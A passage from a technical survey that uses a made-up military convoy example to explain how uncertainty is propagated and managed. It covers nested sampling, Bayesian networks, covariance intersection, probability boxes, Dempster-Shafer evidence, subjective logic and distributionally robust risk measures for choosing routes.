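The first term is uncertainty inherited from the first model, and the second is uncertainty that the second model would have even with a perfect input. In the earlier example, three equally likely moisture levels of 22%, 25% and 28% gave average crossing times of 0.75, 1.2 and 3 hours. The variance of those averages is 0.945. Suppose that ruts and driving add scatter with standard deviations of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.8 hours at the three levels, which adds an average variance of 0.23. The total variance is 1.175, which gives a standard deviation of about 1.1 hours. A perfect moisture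 forecast would remove 80% of the variance on average, so better moisture data would help most.

To use the formula, the analyst needs the second model's average and scatter at every input the first model might produce. The first model's variance alone is not enough. Moisture levels of 12%, 15% and 18% have the same variance as the three levels above, but they give crossing times of 0.33, 0.4 and 0.5 hours, so the inherited variance is about 200 times smaller. The analyst also can't answer questions about rare, long delays directly from a variance.

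*Uncertainty Quantification and Propagation for ACORN, a geometric deep learning tracking pipeline* (Péron, Calafiura and colleagues, 2025) reaches the same conclusion about chains of neural networks. Nobody can write a real network's average and scatter as simple functions of its input, so no usable equation turns one network's variance into the next one's. The paper labels the formula's two terms the other way round, but the first must be the inherited one because it is zero when *X* is known exactly.

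They measured the uncertainty by sampling instead. ACORN reconstructs the paths of particles from the marks they leave in a detector. One network scores possible links between marks and discards those below 0.05. A second network scores the links that survive, and fixed rules join them into tracks. The researchers used Monte Carlo dropout as follows:

1. Run the first network 100 times with dropout on, which produces 100 slightly different sets of surviving links.
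2. Pass every set through the second network with dropout off. The variation in its scores is inherited uncertainty.
3. Run the second network 100 times with dropout on, using one fixed set of links, to measure its own uncertainty.
4. Add the two distributions of uncertainty together.

As the training data grew, aleatoric uncertainty came to dominate. The researchers also found that the second network's poor calibration did not harm the finished tracks, possibly because the final rules mostly depend on whether a score passes a threshold. A badly calibrated part is therefore not always worth fixing. The method probably understates the uncertainty, because the researchers calculate each link's statistics only from the runs in which it survives the first network. A link that survives just 47 of 100 runs can therefore still look certain.

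### Separating what varies from what nobody knows

Nested sampling keeps aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty apart all the way to the quantity of interest. The outer loop draws a value *θ*ⱼ for everything that is fixed but unknown, such as the true strength of the soil. The inner loop holds that value constant and draws *M* sets of conditions *z* that vary from trip to trip, such as wind and traffic. If the planner wants the chance of a delay longer than three hours, each outer draw gives one estimate of it:

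$$\hat{p}_j = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \mathbf{1}\{\mathrm{delay}(\theta_j, z_{ij}) > 3\}.$$

Suppose that in 700 of 1,000 outer draws, the soil is as strong as the map shows and the chance of a long delay is 2%. In the other 300, the soil is weaker and the chance is 45%. The average is 14.9%, which ordinary sampling in a single loop would also give. For one convoy, that average may be all the planner needs.

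The average chance of a long delay, 14.9%, is misleading for ten convoys on the same road because they all cross the same soil. In the nested results, the chance that at least half of them are late is about 15%. It would be about 1% if their delays were independent. The split also shows that testing the soil before sending anyone would be valuable.

Running 1,000 inner draws for each of 1,000 outer draws takes a million simulation runs, so a slow simulation will need a surrogate model. Using fewer inner draws adds sampling noise, which an analyst could mistake for real ignorance about the soil. For example, with 100 inner draws and a true probability of 15%, the estimate has a standard error of 3.6 percentage points.

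The analyst must also supply a probability distribution for the unknowns in the outer loop, and that distribution may be little more than opinion. The result includes model discrepancy only if the analyst draws that as well. Parts that share a condition must also share a single draw of it. If the program draws dust separately for each of the truck's cameras, it will reproduce the false 0.25% however many times it runs.

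### A network from rain to late supplies

A Bayesian network records which variables directly affect which others. It is a diagram with an arrow from each cause, or parent, to its effects, and a table of probabilities for every variable. Together, these define the probability of any combination of events:

$$P(x_1, \dots, x_n) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(x_i \mid \text{parents of } x_i).$$

This is still multiplication, but each factor now accounts for the conditions that affect it. The table uses invented figures to describe a small network for the northern road.

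| Variable | Parents | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Rain | None | 30% |
| Soft ground | Rain | 50% in rain, 10% when dry |
| Crowd on the road | Rain | 5% in rain, 15% when dry |
| Classifier reports a gathering of cars | Crowd, rain | With a crowd: 60% in rain, 90% when dry. Without: 20% in rain, 10% when dry |
| Long delay | Soft ground, crowd | Certain with either, impossible with neither |
| Supplies arrive too late | Long delay | 50% after a long delay, 2% otherwise |

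Before the classifier reports anything, the chance of a long delay is 32% and the chance that the supplies arrive too late is 17%. If the classifier reports a gathering, these chances rise to 63% and 32%.

The classifier's report raises the probability of a crowd from 15% to 61% in dry conditions, but only from 5% to 14% in rain. A planner who received the report without the weather could not tell which case applied. Other dependences matter much less. Rain makes soft ground more likely and crowds less likely, but ignoring that connection changes the initial chance of a long delay only from 32% to 31%. By working through a network, an analyst can find out which connections need to be measured carefully.

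The number of probabilities grows quickly as variables gain parents, and a yes-or-no variable with ten yes-or-no parents needs 1,024 of them. Trials can supply some of the probabilities for terrain, but many of those for crowds will be guesses. The arrows also cannot form a loop, so a network in this form cannot represent an opponent who watches which road the convoys prefer and then chooses where to block. For that, the analyst would need separate copies of the variables for successive days, or a game-theoretic model.

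de Villiers, Laskey and colleagues, in *Uncertainty representation, quantification and evaluation for data and information fusion*, identify four points at which building a model introduces uncertainty, and illustrate them with a Bayesian network about rhino poaching:

- The analyst separates one part of the world from the rest. If one team models terrain and another models crowds, the connection through rain can disappear.
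- Somebody chooses how to represent an observation, as when the researchers in the vehicle trials recorded every vehicle beyond 100 feet as "no vehicle".
- The analyst models how the world produces observations, for example how a truck's engine becomes a pattern of sound at the microphone.
- The analyst models how the world itself changes, for example how soil dries after rain.

They add that modellers often combine random variation and ignorance in a single noise term, which loses the distinction that nested sampling preserves. Their list is useful because an ordinary probability calculation assumes the analyst has already made all four choices correctly.

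### Position estimates that may share errors

All the methods so far require information about how the parts depend on one another. Nodes in a battlefield network often lack this information, because a report may have passed through several other nodes first. Suppose two nodes hold copies of the same report of a truck's position, with a variance of 100 square metres. If each treats the other's copy as new evidence, the stated variance falls to 50. After five such exchanges it is about 3, a standard deviation of 1.8 metres, while the actual error still has a standard deviation of 10 metres.

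Covariance intersection avoids this. Each estimate *x̂* comes with a covariance matrix *P*, which holds the variance in each direction and the relationship between the errors. Ordinary fusion adds the inverses of the two matrices. Covariance intersection takes a weighted average of them, with *ω* between 0 and 1:

$$P^{-1} = \omega P_A^{-1} + (1-\omega)P_B^{-1}, \qquad \hat{x} = P\big[\omega P_A^{-1}\hat{x}_A + (1-\omega)P_B^{-1}\hat{x}_B\big].$$

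According to *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), the engineer can choose the *ω* that minimizes the total variance, and the result will not be overconfident whatever the true correlation. *Source-Resolved Collective Cognition in Robotics* (2026) warns that, despite the method's name, its result is not the overlap of the two regions of uncertainty.

Suppose node A locates the truck well from east to west (variance 100) but poorly from north to south (variance 900), and node B does the opposite. With *ω* at one half, covariance intersection gives a variance of 180 in each direction, for a total of 360, compared with 1,000 for either node alone. Ordinary fusion would give the same position but a variance of 90 in each direction, which is right only if the nodes' errors are independent.

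If both nodes measure in only one direction, covariance intersection selects the more precise of the two, and if they are equally precise, the stated variance doesn't improve. *State Estimation* (2026) calls the method pessimistic because it treats all the data as fully correlated and cannot benefit from independent evidence. *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Robust Fusion and Kalman Filtering Under Unknown Correlations* (2016) gives an example in which the stated bound on the error is very conservative, and proposes an estimate based on a worst-case correlation instead. An engineer who knows that two sensors share no data and no common cause loses precision unnecessarily by using covariance intersection.

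According to *Collaborative Bearing Estimation Using Set Membership Methods* (2023), the guarantee holds only if each estimate is already conservative, meaning that it does not understate its own error. If an opponent's false signals cause a satellite-navigation receiver to report the wrong position with a small variance, covariance intersection will give that report a large influence.

### Bounds on an unknown distribution

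A probability box, or p-box, is for cases where the analyst cannot justify a single probability distribution. It consists of two curves that enclose the true one:

$$\underline{F}(x) \le P(\text{delay} \le x) \le \overline{F}(x).$$

If the analyst knows only that the delay is never negative and averages one hour, the probability of a delay of at least *x* hours cannot exceed 1/*x*. A delay of three hours or more therefore has a probability between zero and one third. More knowledge, such as a maximum delay, brings the upper and lower bounds closer together. *Constructing Probability Boxes and Dempster-Shafer Structures* (Ferson, Kreinovich and colleagues, 2003) also reviews ways to combine probability boxes from several sources, including sources that conflict.

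The boxes for two parts of a delay can be added without knowing how the parts are related. If *X* is the delay from soft ground and *Y* the delay from a crowd, then for any way of splitting *z* hours into *x* + *y*,

$$P(X+Y > z) \le P(X > x) + P(Y > y).$$

The analyst uses the split that gives the smallest sum of probabilities. For example, a total delay above three hours requires either more than one hour from the ground or more than two from the crowd. If those have probabilities of at most 30% and 20%, the chance of a delay above three hours is at most 50%. That limit is of almost no use to a commander who accepts no more than a 10% risk. If the two probabilities were at most 2% and 3%, the overall chance would be at most 5%, and the commander could go ahead even if no one had studied how rain affects crowds.

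Ferson, Nelsen and colleagues (2004), in *Dependence in probabilistic modeling, Dempster-Shafer theory, and probability bounds analysis*, summarise methods for cases where dependence is partly known and cases where it is unknown. Using partial knowledge of dependence is often the best way to narrow a box that is too wide. In the first case, however, even assuming full independence would lower the limit only from 50% to 44%, so the analyst would do better to find out more about the ground.

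### Conflicting evidence

Dempster-Shafer theory handles missing probabilities by letting evidence support a set of answers without dividing that support among the individual answers. A classifier working through dust might assign a mass of 0.6 to "truck" and the remaining 0.4 to "truck, bus or car", because that part of the evidence does not distinguish among the three. The belief in "truck" is 0.6, the mass that supports it specifically. Its plausibility is 1, because none of the mass rules it out.

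Dempster's rule combines the masses *m*₁ and *m*₂ from two sources:

$$m(A) = \frac{1}{1-K}\sum_{B \cap C = A} m_1(B)\,m_2(C), \qquad K = \sum_{B \cap C = \varnothing} m_1(B)\,m_2(C).$$

*K* is the conflict, the mass on pairs of answers that cannot both be true. The rule discards that mass and scales up the rest so that it adds to one. If two classifiers each put 0.6 on "truck" and 0.4 on "cannot tell", the combined mass on "truck" is 0.84. That value is reasonable for independent evidence, but too high if both classifiers used the same recording.

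Zadeh (1986), in *A Simple View of the Dempster-Shafer Theory of Evidence*, objected to the way Dempster's rule discards conflict. His example used doctors' diagnoses, but it also applies to vehicles. One classifier gives 99% to "truck" and 1% to "tractor". The other gives 99% to "bus" and 1% to "tractor". The only answer they share is "tractor", so the rule gives it 100%, even though each classifier gave it only 1%.

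Defenders of the rule point out that Bayes' rule gives the same result from the same figures. The first classifier gave "bus" a probability of zero and the second gave "truck" zero, so if both are completely reliable, the vehicle must be a tractor. They argue that the mistake is to use probabilities of zero from fallible sensors. Daniel, a computer scientist, likewise says that users of the theory often misunderstand the reliability of sources, their dependence and the conflict between them.

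The usual remedy is to reduce each source's masses according to its reliability. If each classifier is 90% reliable, the analyst multiplies its masses by 0.9 and puts the remaining 0.1 on "cannot tell". The combined result is then 47% "truck", 47% "bus", 1% "tractor" and 5% "cannot tell", which is a sensible summary of the disagreement. But the analyst has to know how reliable each source is under the current conditions.

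Other researchers changed the rule itself. Yager's version moves the conflicting mass to "cannot tell", which leaves 99.99% undecided in Zadeh's example. That is safe, but a planner who gets such an answer whenever two sensors disagree will find the system of little use. In Zadeh's example *K* is 0.9999, and a program that reported *K* with its answer would at least alert the planner that something was wrong.

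### Subjective logic

Subjective logic, which Audun Jøsang devised, attaches an explicit amount of uncertainty to each probability. Lance Kaplan of the Army Research Laboratory has helped to develop it, including for Bayesian networks whose probabilities are themselves uncertain. An opinion about a statement consists of belief *b*, disbelief *d* and uncertainty *u*, which add up to one, and a base rate *a*, the probability that someone would assume without evidence. If *r* observations support the statement and *s* count against it, then

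$$b = \frac{r}{r+s+2}, \qquad d = \frac{s}{r+s+2}, \qquad u = \frac{2}{r+s+2}, \qquad P = b + a\,u.$$

Suppose a scout watched the northern road for ten days and found it blocked on two. For the statement "the road is blocked", *b* is 0.17, *d* is 0.67 and the uncertainty *u* is 0.17. With a base rate of 50%, the probability is 25%. With a base rate of 10%, it is 18%. After 100 days with 20 blockages, the uncertainty would be 0.02 and the two base rates would give 21% and 20%. The evidential networks described earlier use the same arithmetic but estimate the amount of evidence.

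If a second scout reports two blockages in ten different days, the planner can add the counts, and the uncertainty falls to 0.09. If both scouts watched on the same ten days, adding the counts would use the same evidence twice. For this case, subjective logic has an averaging rule:

$$b = \frac{b_1u_2 + b_2u_1}{u_1+u_2}, \qquad u = \frac{2u_1u_2}{u_1+u_2}.$$

The result here is the same as one scout's opinion, with an uncertainty of 0.17. The averaging rule is too cautious if the scouts watched on different days, because it doesn't lower the uncertainty to account for the extra evidence. The planner therefore has to know where the evidence came from before choosing a rule.

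With no observations, *u* is 1, which correctly shows that the system has no evidence, but the probability it passes on is the base rate that somebody typed in. An opinion can also look well supported when its evidence is out of date. A hundred quiet days before an opponent arrives in the area give an uncertainty of 0.02, although they are weak evidence of what will happen after the arrival.

### A framework for military networks

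Participants in the 2018 workshop wanted a framework that would carry uncertainty from data to decision. In 2020, Marlin, Abdelzaher and colleagues proposed one for large systems that combine data from many sensors, in *On uncertainty and robustness in large-scale intelligent data fusion systems*. The paper's 14 authors include Kaplan; Jalaian, who helped write the workshop's chapter; and Cobb, who led the experiment on vehicle sounds.

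Their framework covers the sources of uncertainty, ways to represent it and ways to reduce its effects. They use it to plan a workflow, choosing which people, conventional algorithms and machine-learning components handle each step to give the mission the best chance of success despite the uncertainty. According to the Army Research Laboratory's *AI research strengthens certainty in battlefield decision-making* (2021), such a system should keep reaching accurate conclusions despite enemy interference, limited resources and poor communications.

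For the convoy, such a workflow might check an unclear camera image against a vibration sensor when dust is the likely problem, because dust does not affect ground vibration. If tampering is more likely, it might have a person compare several sensors. Either response could be appropriate for the same 60% confidence in an obstacle, so the system needs to identify the source of the uncertainty as well as its size.

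Judging a workflow by the mission's success is a sound principle. In the camera example, a radar and a second camera of the same kind have the same miss rate, and only a calculation for the whole truck shows that the radar is better. The laboratory's claims about results are harder to assess. Its article says that the researchers teach neural networks when they can be sure and "be right about it", but it gives no error rates and describes no test in which conditions changed.

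The laboratory's researchers have continued this work. In a 2022 paper listed by CPS-VO, a website for research on computer-controlled physical systems, Abdelzaher, Kaplan and others warn that learned models can become brittle as they are made to cover larger areas and longer periods. They propose combining these models with explicit rules. For the convoy, one such rule might be the timing check between neighbouring roadside nodes described earlier.

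### Studies of whole pipelines

Recent authors increasingly treat uncertainty as a matter for the whole system. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) describes it as a property of the entire pipeline, including the modelling assumptions, the approximations and the checks on the results, and calls for testing each of these. In this literature, "pipeline" can mean either the steps in building a single model or a chain of models that feed one another, and only the second meaning fits the convoy. *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2025) uses the first, following the steps from collecting data through training to evaluation. Péron and colleagues studied a chain of models, which is closer to the convoy's problem, though their models all process one kind of data from one detector.

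Software is also becoming available. *probly* (2026) presents a package that covers four stages, from building a model with uncertainty estimates to making decisions with them, and works with several common machine-learning tools. It was written because researchers had been combining programs that weren't designed to work together. It can save an engineer months of work on the machine-learning part of a system, but it doesn't supply a terrain model, a crowd model or the probability that dust affects both cameras.

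*Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification for Continuous AI Agent Evaluation* (2026) gives simple limits for a chain of two AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on their own. If the errors in their measured performance have standard deviations *σ*₁ and *σ*₂, the combined figure is

$$\sqrt{\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2} \quad \text{under independence, and at most} \quad \sigma_1+\sigma_2.$$

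For the coding agent Claude Code (0.031) followed by the web-browsing agent Browser Use (0.065), these give 0.072 and 0.096. The paper recommends reporting both and relying on the larger one where safety is at stake. In its simulations, the true value lay between them whenever the errors were positively correlated. The paper also says the smaller figure, which assumes independence, is too low when the correlation is negative. For errors that simply add up, that figure is actually too high, because negatively correlated errors partly cancel. Both figures describe how precisely the agents' scores were measured, not the chance that the second agent will act on a mistake made by the first.

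No published study appears to have combined all the sources of uncertainty listed at the 2018 workshop: edge computing, physical models, social models, machine learning and the people who share the decisions. Péron and colleagues measured inherited uncertainty only in machine learning, and the mobility maps cover only physical uncertainty. Marlin and colleagues' framework has the widest scope of the work described here, but public accounts of it do not include a measured probability for the outcome of a complete mission.

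Getting the data is harder than doing the mathematics, since nested sampling or a Bayesian network could in principle include every source of uncertainty. To learn how rain affects the sensor, the road, the crowd and the radio link together, someone has to record all four on the same days. Separate trials, however thorough, would not show how the four vary together, and the planner could make the same mistake as the team that measured both cameras correctly but still predicted 0.25%.

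## Choosing a decision that holds up when the probabilities are wrong

Choosing a route tends to magnify any errors in the planner's probabilities for the whole journey. Suppose three routes all have a true average delay of six hours, and each estimate has a typical error of one hour. If the planner picks the route with the lowest estimate, that estimate will average about 5.2 hours, so the convoy will tend to arrive later than expected. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, point out that several fields have described this effect under different names, including the "optimizer's curse" in decision analysis.

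### Five measures for three plans

The table gives invented delays, in hours, for a fuller version of the convoy's choice. The short route is the northern road and the long route is the southern one. The split convoy sends half its trucks on each road, and its delays are averages over all the trucks.

| Scenario | Probability | Short route | Long route | Split convoy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 70% | 2 | 6 | 4 |
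| Rain | 20% | 6 | 7 | 6 |
| Blockade | 8% | 20 | 9 | 12 |
| Bridge lost | 2% | 60 | 12 | 30 |

Expected loss weights each delay by its probability. If *L*(*x*, *s*) is the delay of plan *x* in scenario *s*, and *p*ₛ is the scenario's probability, then

$$\mathbb{E}[L(x)] = \sum_s p_s\,L(x,s).$$

The short route has the lowest average time at 5.4 hours, compared with 5.56 for the split convoy and 6.56 for the long route. In *Risk-Adaptive Approaches to Stochastic Optimization*, Royset (2022) considers the average suitable for decisions that people repeat many times with accurate probabilities. Some military missions happen only once, and a good average does not help if that one mission goes badly.

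Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), or the superquantile, is the average loss in the worst stated fraction of cases. For the worst 10%, *α* is 0.9 in the formula

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(x) = \min_{\gamma}\Big\{\gamma + \frac{1}{1-\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\,L(x)-\gamma)\big]\Big\}.$$

In this example, the worst 10% of cases are the blockade and the lost bridge. The short route's CVaR is therefore (0.08 × 20 + 0.02 × 60)/0.1, or 28 hours. The split convoy's is 15.6 hours and the long route's is 9.6, so the long route is the best choice by this measure. Value-at-risk, the delay that a plan stays within 90% of the time, is 6 hours for the short route, 6 for the split convoy and 7 for the long route. A planner who looked only at value-at-risk would miss the difference between the plans, because it ignores how bad the remaining 10% of cases are.

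The best option also depends on the chosen fraction. The long route has the lowest CVaR for any fraction below 50%, the split convoy between 50% and 92%, and the short route above that. Glaz and colleagues' report on the 2018 workshop suggested, in its table of problems, using a continuum of superquantiles and adapting the risk preference to the soldier's state. For this convoy, whoever sets the acceptable risk only has to choose among three broad ranges.

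Buffered probability of exceedance starts from a limit instead of a fraction. *Calculating CVaR and bPOE for Common Probability Distributions* (2018) defines it as one minus the probability level at which the superquantile equals the limit. In other words, for a limit *τ* between the average and the greatest loss, it is the fraction *q* of worst cases whose average loss is exactly *τ*:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_{1-q}(x) = \tau.$$

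Suppose the unit waiting for supplies can hold out for 12 hours. The short route exceeds that limit 10% of the time, but its buffered probability is 34%. If the trip took 100 hours instead of 60 when a bridge was lost, the ordinary probability would still be 10%, but the buffered probability would rise to 42%. The split convoy's buffered probability is 16%, and the long route's is zero because it never takes more than 12 hours.

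*Certifiable Risk-Based Engineering Design Optimization* (2021) splits the buffered figure into the probability of failure and the probability of near-failure. The term "near-failure" can mislead, because for the short route it covers delays of two and six hours, which are far below the limit. These delays count because the failures are so severe that many good journeys must be included to bring the average down to 12 hours.

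Distributionally robust optimization drops the assumption that the probabilities are right. The analyst lists a set of plausible distributions, the ambiguity set 𝒫, and picks the plan with the best worst-case expected loss:

$$\min_x\,\max_{P \in \mathcal{P}}\,\mathbb{E}_P[L(x)].$$

Suppose up to a fraction *e* of the total probability may be assigned to the wrong outcomes. The worst case moves all of *e* from routine journeys to the loss of the bridge. The expected delays then become 5.4 + 58*e* for the short route, 5.56 + 26*e* for the split convoy and 6.56 + 6*e* for the long route. The short route has the lowest expected delay when *e* is below 0.005, the split convoy when *e* is between 0.005 and 0.05, and the long route when *e* is above 0.05.

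So an error of half a percentage point in the probability of losing the bridge is enough to change the decision. With a record of 1,000 journeys, an estimated probability of 2% would have a standard error of about 0.4 percentage points, so even that much data would not be enough to determine whether the short route is best.

Minimax regret needs no probabilities. Regret is the extra delay compared with the best plan for the scenario that actually occurs, and the rule picks the plan whose greatest regret is smallest:

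$$\min_x\,\max_s\,\Big[L(x,s) - \min_{x'} L(x',s)\Big].$$

If the bridge is lost, the short route takes 60 hours and the long route takes 12, so the short route's regret is 48 hours. The long route's greatest regret is 4 hours, which occurs on a routine day.

| Measure | Short route | Long route | Split convoy | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected delay | 5.4 | 6.56 | 5.56 | Short |
| CVaR, worst 10% | 28 | 9.6 | 15.6 | Long |
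| Buffered probability of exceeding 12 hours | 34% | 0% | 16% | Long |
| Worst expected delay, *e* = 0.02 | 6.56 | 6.68 | 6.08 | Split |
| Greatest regret | 48 | 4 | 18 | Long |

CVaR and distributionally robust optimization can give the same result. Royset compares a person who trusts the probabilities but fears bad outcomes with one who cares only about averages but distrusts the probabilities. If the second person allows every probability to be up to ten times its stated value, the worst case for the short route is an 80% chance of a blockade and a 20% chance of a lost bridge. The average delay in that case is 28 hours, which equals the first person's CVaR for the worst 10% of outcomes. A commander can therefore use CVaR to protect against errors in the probabilities as well as bad luck.

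### A flood that nobody listed

Now suppose the opponent does something nobody had considered and floods the southern road by opening a dam upstream. The short route takes 5 hours, the long route 80 and the split convoy 40. Their greatest regrets become 48, 75 and 35 hours, so the split convoy is the best choice by this measure. The long route, which had been best on three of the five measures, now has the highest regret of the three options.

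None of the measures could have given a warning, because each is calculated only over the scenarios the analyst listed. CVaR can multiply a listed scenario's probability by ten, but an unlisted scenario has a probability of zero, which remains zero when multiplied. An ambiguity set can move probability only to outcomes the analyst included, and minimax regret compares plans by their greatest regret over the same list. A plan that is robust over the listed scenarios can therefore be very fragile in an unlisted one. The plan may even make that scenario more likely, since an opponent who sees every convoy take the long route has a good reason to flood it.

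Adding the flood to the list of scenarios helps, but it affects the methods differently. If the flood's probability is taken from the routine scenario's 70%, the long route keeps the lowest CVaR until that probability reaches about 1.4%. Minimax regret switches to the split convoy however improbable the flood is. An analyst can therefore change minimax regret's recommendation by adding a far-fetched scenario, which is a serious weakness in the method.

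### How large to make the ambiguity set

The fraction *e* in the convoy example limits the total variation distance, the measure used earlier for conformal prediction. Total variation ignores how much an outcome changes, so shifting probability from a routine journey to a lost bridge counts the same as shifting it to a rainy journey. *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance* (2016) says that this suits problems where the size of the change does not matter and gives "a rather conservative decision".

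Wasserstein distance takes the size of the change into account. Kuhn and colleagues picture two distributions as piles of sand and ask how cheaply someone could reshape one into the other, where cost is the amount of sand times the distance it travels:

$$W(P,Q) = \min_{\pi}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[d(Z,Z')\big].$$

Here *π* is a plan for moving the sand, *Z* and *Z*′ are the start and end of each move, and *d* is the distance between them. If one set of soil readings is always 21.0% moisture and another is always 21.1%, their Wasserstein distance is 0.1 percentage points, but their total variation distance is 1, the maximum, because they share no values. *Data-Driven Distributionally Robust System Level Synthesis* (2024) gives this as one reason to prefer Wasserstein sets.

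Wasserstein sets also give simple bounds. Suppose each extra point of moisture adds 0.2 hours to the delay, and the true distribution may lie up to one point from the measured one. The expected delay can then rise by at most 0.2 hours. The CVaR for the worst 10% can rise by up to 2 hours, because the whole change may fall on the wettest tenth of days and make them ten points wetter. These bounds need a limit on how steeply the delay rises with moisture, so they do not hold on a road where trucks move slowly up to a certain moisture level and then stop.

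Several methods set the radius, which is the greatest distance allowed, from the amount of data. *Distributionally Robust Chance-Constrained Approximate AC-OPF with Wasserstein Metric* (2017), a paper on electricity grids, considers the formula

$$\varepsilon(N) = D\sqrt{\frac{2}{N}\,\log\frac{1}{1-\beta}},$$

where *N* is the number of observations, *β* is the desired confidence and *D* is the width of the range of possible values. For delays between 2 and 60 hours, 100 journeys and 95% confidence, the radius is about 14 hours. It takes 10,000 journeys to reduce it to 1.4. The paper found the formula too conservative to give a noticeable advantage over ordinary worst-case planning with a reasonable amount of data, and derived a tighter one.

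More recent work tries to shape the set as well as shrink it. *Structured ambiguity sets for distributionally robust optimization* (2023) uses known structure in the uncertainty to avoid the overly cautious bounds that larger sets may give. *Local-discrepancy ambiguity sets for distributionally robust optimization* (2026) replaces the single radius with a list of radii. The method draws artificial samples from candidate distributions, measures how far each sample is from the distribution it came from, and sets the radii to cover those distances.

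All of these methods measure the error that comes from having too few observations of conditions that don't change. The standard guarantees that Kuhn and colleagues review also assume that past data are independent samples from the true distribution. If the war moves from a dry plain to a river delta, a planner with data from 10,000 journeys on the plain would feel justified in choosing a small radius, but it would be centered on the wrong distribution.

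An engineer who expects conditions to change has to choose the radius partly by judgement. That judgement can be based on how much past seasons differed, or on how much of the data an opponent may have planted. Kuhn and colleagues explain that if a fraction *r* of the data comes from an arbitrary contaminating source, the total variation distance between the recorded distribution and the true one is at most *r*. If intelligence officers think an opponent may have planted up to 2% of the road reports, the planner can set *e* to 0.02, and the split convoy is best.

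### The charge of excessive caution

Critics say that planning for the worst case wastes resources on events that will probably never happen. Kuhn and colleagues make this point about ordinary robust optimization, which considers only the worst outcome, however unlikely. Distributionally robust optimization was partly a response to that problem, but it can still be too cautious.

A plan can be needlessly cautious when it guards against worst cases that cannot occur together. *Data-Driven Distributionally Robust System Level Synthesis* calculates the worst distribution for the cost separately from the worst distribution for the safety limits, and notes that this may make its plans conservative. A convoy planner would make the same mistake by assuming a drought when estimating water needs and a flood when estimating delays.

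Caution can also fail to make a plan safer. *Data-driven two-stage conic optimization with zero-one uncertainties* (2020) tests this on a flow network whose nodes can fail. Planning with a total variation set, whatever its size, did no better than planning with past averages, and sometimes did worse. The worst distribution in such a set puts probability only on past observations and the single worst event. If every plan does equally badly in that event, preparing for it cannot improve the choice.

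The usual reply is that the analyst can adjust the level of caution and see how much it worsens the average result. A radius of zero gives the ordinary plan based on past data, and a very large radius gives the pure worst-case plan. In the convoy example, splitting the convoy adds 0.16 hours, or about ten minutes, to the expected delay and cuts the worst listed delay from 60 hours to 30. The long route cuts the worst delay to 12 hours but adds 1.16 hours to the expected delay. Many commanders would readily accept the extra ten minutes, but the extra hour is debatable.

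Kuhn and colleagues also cite ample empirical evidence that distributionally robust decisions can outperform the alternatives, though they say the statistical properties of these methods remain underexplored. Caution is most justified when the ordinary plan is expected to do only slightly better, as the short route is here, because a small error in the probabilities then causes a loss much larger than the plan's expected advantage.

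Engineers face a similar trade-off in ship design. Royset describes work on hydrofoils, the underwater wings that lift a fast vessel out of the water, as in DARPA's EQUiPS programme. The designers choose 17 numbers that define the wing's shape. Five quantities are uncertain, including one that stands in for speed and four properties of the material. The design must give acceptable lift, drag, stress and bending at the tip.

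Accurate simulations take a lot of computation, so the designers predict their results from simulations that take less. They can fit a line through the middle of the results or deliberately err on one side. Royset reports a fit score of 0.77 for a line meant to exceed 75% of the results and 0.73 for one meant to exceed 95%, where 1 is perfect. Each score uses its own measure of error, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the extra caution reduces accuracy only slightly. For lift, the designers have to choose the side carefully, because an overestimate is dangerous if the vessel needs all the lift that the model predicts.

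### Plans with many steps

A convoy makes a series of choices, and each one affects the next. A common approach calculates the cost *V*(*s*) of continuing from situation *s* when the probabilities may be wrong at every step:

$$V(s) = \min_a\,\max_{P \in \mathcal{P}(s,a)}\Big[c(s,a) + \sum_{s'} P(s')\,V(s')\Big].$$

Here *a* is an action, *c* is its immediate cost and *s*′ is the next situation. Robust reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error, often uses the same equation with a simulator in place of a table.

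Caution accumulates over the stages of a plan. If an extra 2% chance of disaster is plausible at each of ten stages, the plan allows for an extra 18% chance overall, even when a cause such as the weather could not be at its worst at every stage. An engineer can reduce this excess caution by limiting the total error across stages, but the calculation becomes harder because the stages can no longer be solved separately.

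*Distributionally Robust Optimization for Sequential Decision Making* (2018) ran 2,000 experiments for a range of Wasserstein radii. With a radius of zero, the method reproduced the plan based on past data, and with a radius of 2 or more, the classical worst-case plan. The paper leaves open how to choose a good radius between 0 and 2.

In feedback control, the plan can also change the uncertainty. *Data-Driven Distributionally Robust System Level Synthesis* therefore lets both the centre and the radius of its ambiguity set depend on the control policy. If the opponent reacts to the convoy's choice of road, the convoy's ambiguity set also needs to depend on that choice.

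*Welfare at Risk* (2025) applies risk measures to public policy, using superquantiles and buffered probabilities to evaluate policies by their effect on the people who do worst. It measures gains, while the convoy example measures losses, so its bad outcomes lie at the low end. A programmer who reuses code from one field in the other has to check the sign, because a reversed sign would make the program average the best cases.

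### Robust Decision Making

RAND, an American research organisation that works for the armed forces, developed Robust Decision Making for problems where people cannot agree on probabilities at all. An analyst starts from a proposed plan and looks for the conditions in which it fails:

1. List the plans, the goals and the uncertain quantities, with a plausible range for each quantity.
2. Run a model of every plan in hundreds or thousands of combinations of those quantities, without saying which are likely.
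3. Search the results for a simple description of the cases where a plan misses its goal.
4. Show decision-makers those cases, improve the plan and repeat.

For the convoy, the analyst might keep rain at 20% and vary the probability of a blockade, *k*, and of a lost bridge, *b*. The short route then has the lowest expected delay of the three plans only when

$$32b + 10k < 1.6.$$

If the chance of losing the bridge is 2%, the short route is best as long as the chance of a blockade is below 9.6%. If the chance of losing the bridge is 4%, the chance of a blockade must be below 3.2%. The commander can ask intelligence officers whether the chance of a blockade is above or below 3%, which is easier to answer than a question about exact probabilities.

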